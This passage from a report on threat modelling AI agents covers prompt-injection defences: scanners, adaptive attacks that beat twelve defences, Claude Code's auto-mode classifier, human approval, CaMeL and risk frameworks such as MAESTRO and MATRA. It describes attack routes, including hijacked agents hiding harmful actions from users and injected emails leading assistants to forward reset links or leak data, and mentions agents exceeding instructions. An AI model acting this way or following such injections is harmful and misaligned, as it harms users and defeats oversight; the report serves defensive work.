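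Yang and colleagues also examined the scanners' errors and found that many false alarms involved sensitive actions the skill needed for its purpose, such as using a password to log in. Some missed attacks fell outside the scanner's rules. In others, the scanner flagged the malicious instruction but rated it as minor, or its language model later discarded the warning. Improving skill-vetter's instructions helped in eight of nine tests, so developers can correct some of these errors.

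A scanner's performance also depends on its underlying model. On one set of real skills, a Tencent scanner scored 0.79 out of 1 with Qwen3.6 and 0.16 with DeepSeek-V4.

*After the Party* (2026) reported less favourable results, with scanners detecting between 22 and 61 per cent of problematic skills in OpenClaw's public collection. Yang and colleagues' test was probably easier because they had removed skills that were risky or suspicious but not clearly malicious.

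Scanners also give different results because they look for different things. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), by researchers at the OpenClaw Foundation and Nvidia, compared three scanners on 67,453 skills. Of the skills flagged by at least one scanner, 81.9 per cent were flagged by only one. VirusTotal, which looks for known malicious files, flagged 150 of the 206 skills with a malicious verdict. SkillSpector, which looks for risky behaviour by agents, flagged only 14 of those 206 skills but about three-quarters of the 25,504 with a suspicious verdict. Requiring all three scanners to flag a skill would therefore let most problems through.

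### No successes in 300 attempts

Suppose the library tests its assistant with 300 injected emails and none succeeds. Its true attack success rate may still be above zero. If the rate were 1 per cent and the attempts were independent, the chance of seeing no successes would be:

```
(1 − 0.01)^300 ≈ 0.05
```

Even if 1 per cent of attempts succeeded, the library would see no successes about one time in twenty. Statisticians use this 5 per cent cut-off in a shortcut called the rule of three. After n independent attempts without a success, the highest reasonably plausible success rate is about 3/n.

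| Attempts without a success | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

If each hostile email had a 1 per cent chance of success, 20 a year would give attackers about an 18 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The library would need 3,000 tests without a successful attack to support a claim that the success rate is no higher than 0.1 per cent.

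Those tests have to be independent. If the library sends one email 300 times, it learns only about that email. If it sends 30 rewordings of each of ten techniques, and the rewordings of a technique succeed or fail together, it has effectively run only ten tests. As many as 26 per cent of similar techniques could still work.

The calculation also assumes that the evaluator detects every success. If it missed successes at the same rate as the evaluator that missed 21 of 48, the true success rate could be as high as about 1.8 per cent even with none detected in 300 attempts.

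The limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. No number of clean tests with familiar injections would have predicted how well Ye and colleagues' imitations of a model's own reasoning worked. The library should also repeat its tests after each change to the assistant's model, system prompt or tools, because any of these changes can make old results misleading.

### Whether the attack surface has shifted

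Agent software still has many code flaws, even if the attack surface has shifted from code to language. Xu and colleagues cite 512 reported vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, eight of them critical. The security company Expel tracks 50 CVE records associated with Anthropic's Claude. Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story* highlights three, which allow command execution, data theft and command injection. Users can fix all three by updating Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Expel says that scanners cover only 44 per cent of the records, so a scan can miss even known flaws.

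Better conventional scanning can help. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) uses taint tracking to find suspicious paths through an MCP server's code, then runs the server to check whether an attack works. In its developers' test, it missed 7.7 per cent of vulnerable servers and raised no false alarms on harmless ones, while two existing scanners each missed at least 63.8 per cent. One of them, from Cisco, also raised false alarms because it relied on tools' descriptions and flagged powerful but harmless tools as unsafe.

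Attackers can also exploit conventional software flaws by sending text to an agent. Suppose the library's catalogue tool has the same fault as the log-in page and inserts a book's title directly into an SQL command. A stranger emails to ask about a book, but the "title" is a fragment of SQL. The assistant copies it into the catalogue search, and the database runs the attacker's command. The attack doesn't require the model to disobey anyone. A static scanner could find this fault if it treated the tool's inputs as untrusted, and a parameterised query would fix it completely.

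Xu and colleagues examined 62 files and found that 22 were vulnerable to text passing through a model. The flaws were familiar types, including seven cases of SQL injection and five of command injection. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) describes language models as a possible new source of untrusted input for existing dangerous operations. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang include SQL injection in their survey for the same reason, but only where a model changes how the attack happens or what it can do.

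AI systems are also getting better at attacking ordinary software. CVE-Bench tests whether an agent can exploit real flaws in web applications. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists a best result of 10 per cent in March 2025 for agents that received no description of the flaw, and 90 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI used only 34 of the 40 tasks and a version of the benchmark with known grading problems, but the improvement is too large to dismiss.

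Participants in the CVE Program's July forum said they were receiving more reports as a result, including real flaws, duplicates and false alarms, and found the pace hard to sustain. Several speakers cautioned that the number of published vulnerabilities was growing much faster than the number that attackers used. AI was also helping with repairs. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One said about 80 per cent of the AI-generated fixes he discussed needed no human changes.

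The best argument for a shift is that if AI helps developers find and repair code flaws quickly while prompt injection remains possible, language attacks could make up a growing share of the remaining risk. But that depends on whether developers repair flaws faster than attackers exploit them, and the forum's participants didn't agree that developers were keeping up.

The evidence so far suggests that attacks through language add to conventional software vulnerabilities rather than replace them. The Cline and EchoLeak attacks both combined injected text with weaknesses in the software around the model. The library should therefore keep scanning its code and packages, because an attacker who can influence the assistant's tool calls may be able to reach flaws that were previously hard to exploit. However, fixing everything the scanner reports no longer closes every easy route into the library.

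## Which defences a threat model can rely on

The library can patch the faults that a scanner reports, but it needs other defences against a hostile email. Some are probabilistic, meaning they can make an attack less likely to succeed. These include an input filter, a model trained to resist injection, a monitor that checks the agent's actions and a librarian who approves them. Others are hard limits, which ordinary code enforces regardless of the model's output. For example, an assistant without a mail tool can't send mail, even if a hostile email persuades it to try.

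A threat modeller can rely on a hard limit as long as the code that enforces it works. A probabilistic defence only lowers the success rate of attacks, so the modeller needs to know who measured the new rate and how hard they tried to break the defence.

### Twelve defences and attackers who adapt

Developers often test a defence on a fixed set of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead adapted their attacks to each of 12 existing defences. Developers had reported attack success rates close to zero for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded against most of them more than 90 per cent of the time.

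The 12 defences work in four ways:

- Three change the prompt. Spotlighting marks text to show the model which parts to trust, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a passage that a computer has optimised against known jailbreaks.
- Three retrain the model. StruQ and Meta-SecAlign teach it to separate instructions from data, and Circuit Breakers targets jailbreaks.
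- Four add a filter, a separate classifier that blocks suspicious text. These are Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- Two rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a second model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats a failure as a sign of injection. MELON runs the agent again with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool calls, they probably came from the data.

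Nasr and colleagues chose the attack methods they thought most likely to beat each defence. Each method generated a text, scored the result and revised the text. In one, a model proposed attacks and learned from their scores. In another, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the best earlier attempts, with up to 800 tries per scenario. A third used the target model's gradients, but only against RPO. More than 500 people also competed for $20,000 in prizes by attacking some of the defences by hand.

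The table gives results for the rewriting method on AgentDojo, the benchmark of tasks that require tools. The fixed attack is the benchmark's standard attack.

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
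| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on Gemini but only 29 per cent of the adaptive ones. It also cut the number of ordinary tasks Gemini completed by almost half. When the adaptive attack succeeded, it needed a median of 46 tries against PIGuard and 14 against Spotlighting.

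The retrained models did no better. Attacks succeeded every time against StruQ and 96 per cent of the time against Meta-SecAlign, whose developers had reported 2 per cent. RPO failed against 98 per cent of jailbreaks and Circuit Breakers against all of them. The new attacks also got past Data Sentinel every time, although its developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks. The attacks made the model do a different task about as accurately as if it had no defence.

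People did better than the automated search. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attacked, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent of them. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75 per cent.

These results show what an attacker can eventually achieve with many tries and detailed feedback, including the filters' own confidence scores. They don't measure the chance that one email will work. In one scenario of the human contest, MELON reduced the success rate per submission from 11.1 to 0.4 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro in reasoning mode. That would help against people who each send the library one careless injection, and Nasr and colleagues also consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. But the library should assume that someone who can practise against the same filter will get past it.

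Adding a second probabilistic defence may help less than multiplying the two failure rates would imply. If a filter misses 10 per cent of injections and the model follows 5 per cent, injections succeed 0.5 per cent of the time only if the two failures are independent. An injection that resembles an ordinary office request may be more likely than average to get past both. The adaptive attacks still worked when Nasr and colleagues combined several filters.

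### Monitoring what the agent does

A monitor can check an action just before the agent takes it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fast first check that blocks anything doubtful and a slower second check that reconsiders what the first one blocked.

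The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the web pages or files the agent has read, so text injected into them can't reach the classifier directly. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations either, so a hijacked agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action.

In Anthropic's tests, the classifier blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data and 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as having the user's consent.

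An outside company, Trajectory Labs, later tested auto mode with 72 indirect injection scenarios, each run ten times. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports no successes in 720 attempts against any of three Claude models. By the rule of three, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4 per cent if the attempts were independent, or about 4 per cent if the ten runs of a scenario succeed or fail together. The attackers had also developed their texts against an older Claude model and did not adapt them to auto mode. Nasr and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that later attacks will also fail.

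Anthropic's latest models provided most of the protection themselves. Without auto mode, the average attack success rate against them was only 0.09 per cent. OpenAI's comparable review mode made a larger difference, cutting the rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03 to 5.83 per cent.

### Approval by a person

People stop reading approval requests they see all day, so asking a person to approve each action may not be safer than relying on a classifier. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't show how many dangerous ones users would catch.

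Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous permission requests, using 1,053 paid software testers. It replaced one permission request in each tester's session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it, whereas auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

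Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was about to make auto mode the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. But neither problem easily explains the decline within sessions, and that decline matters for the library. If its assistant answers 20,000 outside emails a year, the librarians would have to approve about 80 replies every working day. If they caught 13.6 per cent of the harmful ones, a 0.5 per cent attack success rate would fall only to 0.43 per cent.

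People might pay more attention to approval requests if they received fewer of them. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it shows them, although many of those rejections may have nothing to do with safety. The library could ask for approval only when a reply contains a reader's data or goes to an address that nobody there has written to before.

An approval request also has to show what the agent is about to do. In Gray Swan's second contest, agents carried out harmful actions and then gave users answers that concealed them. A librarian who sees only the final answer must rely on the hijacked model's account of what it has already done. If the model writes the approval request, it can describe an email to a stranger as a routine reply. Ordinary code should therefore build the request from the tool call and show the actual recipient, text and attachments. Even then, the librarian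 may not notice that a plausible address belongs to an attacker.

### Limits that ordinary code enforces

A hard limit doesn't require the model or the librarian to recognise an attack. The table shows how several limits would change what a stranger's email could do.

| Limit | What the email can no longer cause | What it can still cause |
|---|---|---|
| No mail tool | The assistant sends mail | A misleading draft that a librarian sends |
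| A credential for one reader's record | The theft of every reader's data | The theft of that record |
| A fixed list of destinations | Mail to the attacker's address | False messages to the listed addresses |
| A sandbox, which isolates the agent from other files and the network | Damage outside the sandbox | Damage to whatever the agent needs inside it |
| A rule that keeps readers' records out of outside mail | A reply that contains a borrowing record | A reply with a false statement or a harmful link |

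These limits can fail if their code or settings are wrong. EchoLeak got data past a list of approved domains because one domain on the list belonged to a service that would fetch other addresses. Anthropic notes that a sandbox must be configured for each new capability, and that giving the agent access to the network or the host machine breaks the isolation.

### CaMeL step by step

Each limit in the table removes an ability for every task. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2025, instead sets different limits for each request. It builds on Willison's dual LLM pattern, in which a privileged model plans the work without reading untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools.

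Suppose a librarian asks the library's assistant to answer yesterday's message from the lecturer. A simplified CaMeL program for this might be:

```
message = find_email(sender="lecturer", day="yesterday")
title = ask_quarantined("Which book is this about?", message)
copies = search_catalogue(title)
reply = ask_quarantined("Answer the question", message, copies)
send_email(to=message.sender, body=reply)
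```

The process, which Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) describe in *CaMeLoT*, would go like this:

1. The privileged model receives the librarian's request and writes the program in a restricted form of Python. It hasn't seen the lecturer's message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the message under the name `message` but doesn't show the contents to the privileged model.
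3. The quarantined model reads the message and returns the title. It can return a wrong title, but it can't call a tool.
4. The interpreter attaches capabilities to each value, recording where it came from and who may read it. The title came from the message, so the interpreter marks it as untrusted too.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a short Python function. The policy checks the tool, its arguments and their capabilities, then allows or refuses the call.

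Hardy's capabilities gave a program the right to use a particular file, whereas CaMeL's are labels on data, and the policies determine what those labels permit.

If the lecturer's message contains an instruction to send her the list of overdue loans, the program doesn't send it, because none of its code opens that list. Untrusted text can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new step.

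This separation doesn't prevent every attack. Nikolaou and colleagues describe a program that reads messages from a channel, asks the quarantined model for Bob's email address and sends Bob a note. Someone who posts in the channel could supply a false address. The program would run as planned, but the note would go to the attacker. A policy that refuses recipients from untrusted sources could stop this, but it would also block the note when the address was correct.

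### CaMeL's results and cost

*SecureClaw* (2026), a paper on a competing system, reports that none of AgentDojo's 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL. However, CaMeL completed only 29 of the benchmark's 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw.

The absence of successful attacks isn't surprising, since most AgentDojo attacks require a tool call that the plan doesn't contain. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL out of their tests for this reason and suggested testing such defences on tasks where the agent's actions depend on the data it reads.

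How much CaMeL reduces task completion is less certain. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports a completion rate of 67 per cent on AgentDojo, more than twice the 30 per cent in the SecureClaw comparison. That comparison required changes to CaMeL's code, and differences in models or settings could explain much of the gap. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports a more useful comparison within one system, in which switching on CaMeL's policies halved the number of AgentDojo banking tasks it completed.

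Planning without seeing the data is harder when an agent operates a computer through its screen, because the privileged model has to prepare for windows and error messages it can't see. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), these plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo.

CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when several agents work together, even if each one uses CaMeL. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants over Slack. A second agent fetched the applicants' details from a database that contained an injection. The coordinator treated the details as untrusted but included the summary in its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent's privileged model treated the whole request as trusted and added a step that emailed the applicants'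 details to the attacker.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by passing instructions and data between agents separately. In their benchmark, 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when each agent used CaMeL on its own, and 0.0 per cent with the new method. They had switched off CaMeL's policies, so these figures measure only whether untrusted data could change the plan. Agents completed fewer tasks with the new method, but the drop was modest for the strongest models.

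### Information-flow control

CaMeL's labels are a form of information-flow control, an older technique for keeping secrets out of public outputs and untrusted data out of sensitive operations. Garby and colleagues use two labels, "untrusted" and "secret". A value can have either, both or neither, and anything computed from two values gets the labels of both:

```
labels(result) = labels(x) ∪ labels(y)
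```

If the assistant combines a stranger's email (untrusted) with a borrowing record (secret), the result is both untrusted and secret. The library could then forbid secret values in outside mail and untrusted values in the recipient field. This method labels everything the model produces after reading untrusted text as untrusted, so unlike taint tracking that looks for an attacker's words in the model's output, it doesn't have to determine how the text influenced the model.

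The strongest guarantee of this kind is noninterference, which means that changing a secret can't affect anything an outsider sees. For a language model, whose output is partly random, it means that changing the secret can't affect the probability of any public output.

Tracking can miss information that a program reveals by not doing something. Garby and colleagues found such a leak in CaMeL, and it works roughly like this:

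```
rich = True
tmp = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email("The balance is high")
```

If the balance is above the threshold, `tmp` becomes false and is labelled secret. The fourth line leaves `rich` unchanged, and CaMeL doesn't label it secret because the program never assigned it a new value. The program sends the email, which reveals that the balance is high. An injected message can't add these lines to a plan, so an attacker would need the privileged model to happen to write a plan with this structure. The flaw still shows that CaMeL's labels don't guarantee noninterference.

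Garby and colleagues designed a programming language for agents and used a computer to check their proof that its labels don't have such gaps. The proof still allows a program to leak a little information by failing to finish. In tests on the banking tasks, their agent resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did when run without its policies.

FIDES also combines two models with information-flow control. Its noninterference proof covers only one fixed way of running an agent. It has an optional exception for values with few possibilities, such as yes or no, because an attacker can do little with them. The exception makes the system more useful, but a yes or no can matter a great deal when it decides whether to delete a reader's account.

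### Six design patterns

A developer can get some of this protection with a simpler design. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to cause a harmful action. The table applies these designs to the library.

| Pattern | How the library could use it | What it leaves open |
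|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks one of ten fixed actions and never sees the results | The wrong action from the list |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any mail | False content in those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each email and can return only "loan request" or "other" | A wrong label for that email |
| Dual LLM | The privileged model handles the quarantined model's answers without seeing them | False content in those answers |
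| Code then execute | The model writes a program before reading any mail, as in CaMeL | False content in the program's data |
| Context minimisation | The software removes a reader's question before the model writes its answer from the catalogue results | A bad search based on the question, or injections in the results |

The patterns restrict agents to particular kinds of work. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents that depend on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees. In their ten case studies, an assistant that searches a computer's files could use four of the patterns, but a software engineering agent could use only the dual LLM pattern.

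### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quicker test for a proposed design. It lists three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

Under Meta's Agents Rule of Two, which was inspired by Willison's lethal trifecta, an agent should have at most two of three properties in any one session unless a person or another reliable check supervises it. The properties are processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state or communicate externally.

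The library's assistant has all three properties. The library could remove any one of them, as with the trifecta, but each choice leaves some risk. If the assistant reads mail only from staff, a staff member can still forward a stranger's email containing the injection. An assistant without access to private data can still send spam under the library's name or reserve every copy of a book. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a diagram that marks any two properties as "Safe", which is too strong. The library could classify its reservation system as sensitive, which would give the assistant all three properties again, but the result would then depend on how the library defines "sensitive".

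Memory is another problem, because the rule applies to one session at a time and a false note can take effect in a later one. The library would have to treat saved notes as untrustworthy inputs too.

The rule's main exception is human approval, which Anthropic's study shows can be weak. Meta acknowledges that users may confirm a warning without reading it, and that the rule doesn't easily fit some of the uses people most want, such as agents that work in the background. It also recommends using the rule alongside other protections. The rule helps identify dangerous combinations early, but a design that follows it can still be unsafe.

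### What hard limits leave open

An attacker can put false content in a field that the plan allows. The text of the lecturer's message can affect the assistant's reply, so CaMeL could still send her a wrong answer or a harmful link. The assistant might also show the false content to a librarian. Tallam and Miller describe a document whose hidden instruction survives in a summary. A person who reads the summary may follow the instruction, and no policy on tools can stop them.

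Permitted actions can also do harm. Suppose a librarian asks the assistant to reserve every book that a lecturer lists in an email. The plan contains a loop that reserves each title. If the email lists 5,000 titles, the assistant makes 5,000 reservations without departing from its plan. The library would need a separate limit on the number of reservations.

The library also has to write the policies correctly. A policy that lets the assistant email any address in the staff directory would be unsafe if the directory included a mailing list with outside subscribers. Tallam and Miller warn that organisations with hundreds of tools may end up with inconsistent and duplicated policies. CaMeL's policies apply to one tool call at a time, so they can't easily express a requirement about the whole task, such as closing every ticket the agent opens. Nikolaou and colleagues check such requirements before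 the plan runs, although their method can reject safe plans.

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so if a librarian copies an instruction from a website into her own message, it reaches the privileged model. Information can also leak through behaviour that the labels don't cover. If a program fetches a public web page once for each book a reader has overdue, the site's owner can count the visits to learn how many books are overdue.

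Stricter policies can reduce some of these risks, but they also block more legitimate work. The library might accept those restrictions to protect borrowing histories, because it can't undo a disclosure. For false catalogue answers, which it can correct, it might rely on filters and occasional approval. If librarians want one assistant to read any email, open any record and write to anyone, they will have to depend on probabilistic defences for the most serious harms too.

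## Building a threat model for an agent, with a worked example

To choose between these defences, an organisation has to know which harms matter most in its own deployment and how they could happen. Several published methods can help, but most are mainly lists of threats. A list helps a team work out what can go wrong, but to decide what to do first, the team also needs a procedure for estimating the risk each threat poses to its own agent.

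### STRIDE applied to agents

STRIDE, the checklist Microsoft's engineers used, still works for the ordinary software around a model. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, considers it a good starting point for agents but too narrow for AI-specific threats such as poisoned training data. He also thinks it handles autonomous behaviour and interactions between agents poorly.

A stranger's email that hijacks an assistant doesn't fit neatly into STRIDE's categories. The sender may be who he claims to be, and nobody altered his message on the way, so there is no spoofing or tampering. Elevation of privilege is the closest match, because the stranger gains the use of the owner's authority. But a data-flow diagram shows the email as just another arrow into a process, and nothing in the checklist prompts the modeller to consider that the email's wording can act as a command.

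In *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, Leath and Huang (2026) attribute the difficulty of threat modelling for agents to trust boundaries. In conventional software, these boundaries stay fairly fixed, so a modeller can examine them one at a time. An agent's model chooses which tools to use during each run, and therefore which boundaries to cross.

### MAESTRO

Huang published an alternative, MAESTRO, through the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit security body. It divides an agent and its surroundings into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem. The modeller checks each layer against a list of typical threats, looks for attacks that cross layers, assesses the risks, plans mitigations and keeps monitoring.

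MAESTRO's layers draw attention to things a diagram of the agent might leave out, such as monitoring logs that expose private data. They also bring up more ordinary problems. When the security firm Bishop Fox applied MAESTRO to a flight-booking agent in *Taking Maestro in Stride*, one of the threats it identified was too little computing power to meet demand.

MAESTRO helps much less with ranking threats. Huang gives risk assessment a single step, in which the modeller rates likelihood and impact with a risk matrix. The layers can also be hard to apply consistently. Leath and Huang place tool execution in the third layer in one passage and the fourth in another. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released for open peer review in June, has ten layers in three domains, so a team should note which version it used.

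Leath and Huang built MAESTRO into TITO, a tool that reads an agent's code and drafts a threat model. On a sample agent, TITO found 24 assets, 169 data flows and 9 threats in about three seconds. Those counts don't show how many threats it missed. For one moderately complex agent, it produced 204 recommendations. TITO ranks recommendations by how many threats each one addresses, so one that addresses a dozen minor threats ranks above one that addresses a single serious threat, even though the serious threat could do more harm.

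### OWASP's list and MITRE ATLAS

OWASP (2025) released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, with input from more than 100 researchers, companies and other contributors. The ten risks are:

- goal hijacking
- tool misuse
- abuse of identity and privilege
- supply-chain vulnerabilities
- unexpected code execution
- poisoning of memory and context
- insecure communication between agents
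- cascading failures
- exploitation of people's trust in agents
- rogue agents

A team can use the list to check that it hasn't forgotten a whole type of attack, but it shouldn't add up the entries as if they were separate risks, because one attack can involve four of them. The security company Straiker points out in *OWASP Just Released Its First Top 10 for Agentic AI* that a hijacked goal can lead to tool misuse and then to cascading failures, which people miss because they trust the agent's confident answer.

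OWASP also keeps an older Top 10 for language-model applications in general. OWASP (2026) says its contributors tested the latest edition against thousands of real incidents. Excessive agency, which means giving an agent more power than its job requires, is now third. Michael Bargury, who investigated the Cline release, says this is the risk on which expert opinion and the incident data agree most clearly. His company, Zenity, sells security for agents, but the Cline release supports his view. Even so, a company can't rely on an industry-wide ranking to set its priorities, because a highly ranked threat may not apply to its agent. Memory poisoning, for example, isn't a threat to an agent without long-term memory.

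MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of how attackers target AI systems. It sorts attacks into tactics (the attacker's aims) and techniques (ways to achieve them). In September 2025 it covered 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). The catalogue grows quickly, and Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* counted 84 techniques two months later.

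ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique. "Feasible", for example, means that the technique has worked in a research setting. The grades help a modeller separate attacks that people have used from those that researchers have only shown to be possible, but they don't measure how likely a technique is to work against a particular agent. MITRE (2026) used ATLAS to map attacks on OpenClaw and identify the techniques that attackers depend on, which are good places for controls. MITRE is also preparing attack scenarios that defenders can run themselves, beginning with prompt injection against organisations' chatbots (*Secure AI v2 Release*, 2026).

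In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) sorts threats by the component they affect and by how long they take to develop. Chu argues that lists sorted by type of attack don't tell a designer where to put a control. For example, such a list may call both a mathematically altered input and a document that poisons an agent's memory "adversarial inputs", but the first needs a fix in the model and the second needs one in the memory software. None of the benchmarks in the survey tested attacks that develop across sessions, so those are harder to quantify in a threat model.

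### MATRA and its OpenClaw case study

Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026), in *MATRA*, use lists like these as raw material for a risk assessment of one deployment. MATRA has four stages:

1. The modeller draws a data-flow diagram and lists the assets.
2. The modeller chooses the plausible sources of harm, leaving out people with no motive or no way in. The system's owners then rate the harm as low, moderate or high if each asset loses its confidentiality, integrity or availability.
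3. For each serious harm, the modeller draws an attack tree. The harm is at the top, with the objectives an attacker must achieve below it, then the techniques for each objective, and finally the specific routes in this system.
4. The modeller rates each route's likelihood from the attacker's skill and the existing controls. The easiest route determines the rating for an objective. The hardest objective determines the rating for the whole attack, because the attacker has to achieve all of them. Likelihood and impact together give a risk score from 1 to 9.

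In the case study, a hypothetical developer runs an online booking service and uses OpenClaw as an assistant. The agent takes his instructions through the messaging app Telegram, answers customers' email, runs commands and has full access to the live database. Van hamme and colleagues found seven assets and nine harmful scenarios, eight of them with a high impact. They considered four sources of harm: a malicious customer, a competitor, an opportunistic outsider and an accident. The table gives their scores for three scenarios.

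| Scenario | Source | Default score | Score after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of customers' records | Malicious customer | 9 | 9 with a sandbox; 3 with restricted mail recipients and web addresses cleaned out of replies |
| A huge database query that stops the service | Competitor | 9 | 3 with limits on queries |
| Corrupted booking records | Accident | 6 | 3 with read-only access to the database |

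The sandbox stopped commands from sending data over the network, but it made no difference to the theft because the mail tool ran outside it. Telegram also loads images automatically, so the agent could still leak a record by putting it in an image's URL, as Copilot did in EchoLeak. The likelihood of injection stayed high in every version because the agent has to read customers' mail.

The score of 3 for theft depends on who is on the list of permitted recipients. If the agent answers support mail, the list has to include customers, and the attacker in this scenario is a customer. The list would stop the agent from sending records to strangers, but not to him.

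The agent can corrupt the records without an attacker. The developer asks it to cancel unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. The agent leaves "unpaid" out of its database command and cancels paid bookings too, which triggers mistaken notices and refunds. Read-only access would prevent this, but it would also stop the agent from carrying out the correct command. Van hamme and colleagues also suggest letting a person confirm a change before the database saves it, so the agent could still cancel bookings.

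These scores are judgements on a coarse scale, so a fall from 9 to 3 doesn't mean that the risk fell by two-thirds. The score for corrupted records also looks a little high, because each scenario gets the highest rating from any source. Van hamme and colleagues rate deliberate damage to the database as high but accidental damage as moderate. With the moderate rating, the scores would be 4 and 2.

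Counting only the easiest route can also hide progress. If an attacker has three equally easy ways to get data out and the developer closes two, the score stays the same. Van hamme and colleagues therefore advise looking at the full set of routes as well. They suggest that test results could replace some of the expert judgement. This is possible for a simple agent if the modeller accepts rough numbers.

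### An accountancy firm's assistant

The following firm, its assistant, and all the probabilities and costs are invented for illustration.

An accountancy firm has 12 employees and 500 clients. Its AI assistant can read the shared inbox, search client files, send mail and fetch web pages. An employee typically asks it to answer a client's message after checking that client's file and the current tax rules. The assistant has no long-term memory, nobody approves its emails, and its chat window displays plain text without images. The threat model should state all three facts as assumptions.

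The firm starts with its assets and the worst realistic harm to each:

| Asset | Harm | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Client files, including tax returns and bank details | Someone outside the firm reads them | High |
| The firm's name on outgoing mail | Clients follow false payment instructions | High |
| Online accounts that reset passwords through the inbox | Someone takes them over | High |
| Advice to clients | A client misses a deadline | Moderate |
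| The computing budget | The assistant runs up a large bill | Low |

It then lists who can write to each entry point, with an assumption that would be easy to make and wrong:

| Entry point | Who can write there | Mistaken assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's chat | Employees | They type everything themselves, when they also paste in text from emails |
| Inbox | Anyone with the address | Mail from a client's account comes from the client, when a thief may control the account |
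| Client files | Employees, and clients who upload documents | These are internal records |
| Web pages | Whoever runs or comments on the site | The assistant visits only official tax sites, when it can open any address it reads in an email |
| Tool descriptions | The tools' suppliers | The text stays as it was on the day of installation |

Dehghantanha distinguishes five kinds of attacker, which the firm can use to check this table. An outsider who talks to the agent directly is unlikely here, because only employees can use the chat. People who plant text in content are the main concern. The firm should also consider suppliers, its own employees, and hijacked outside services, such as a client's mail account.

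### The authority behind each tool

For each tool, the firm compares what a normal task needs with what the credential allows:

| Tool | What a task needs | What the credential allows |
|---|---|---|
| Read mail | The message to answer | Every message in the inbox |
| Search files | One client's folder | All 500 folders |
| Send mail | A reply to one person | Any message and any file, to anyone |
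| Fetch web pages | A page of tax guidance | A request to any public address, including one with private data in it |

An assistant with access to the inbox can expose accounts it isn't connected to. For example, an attacker can request a new password for the firm's tax-filing account, and the filing site will send a reset link to the inbox. If he then persuades the assistant by email to forward the link, he can take over the account.

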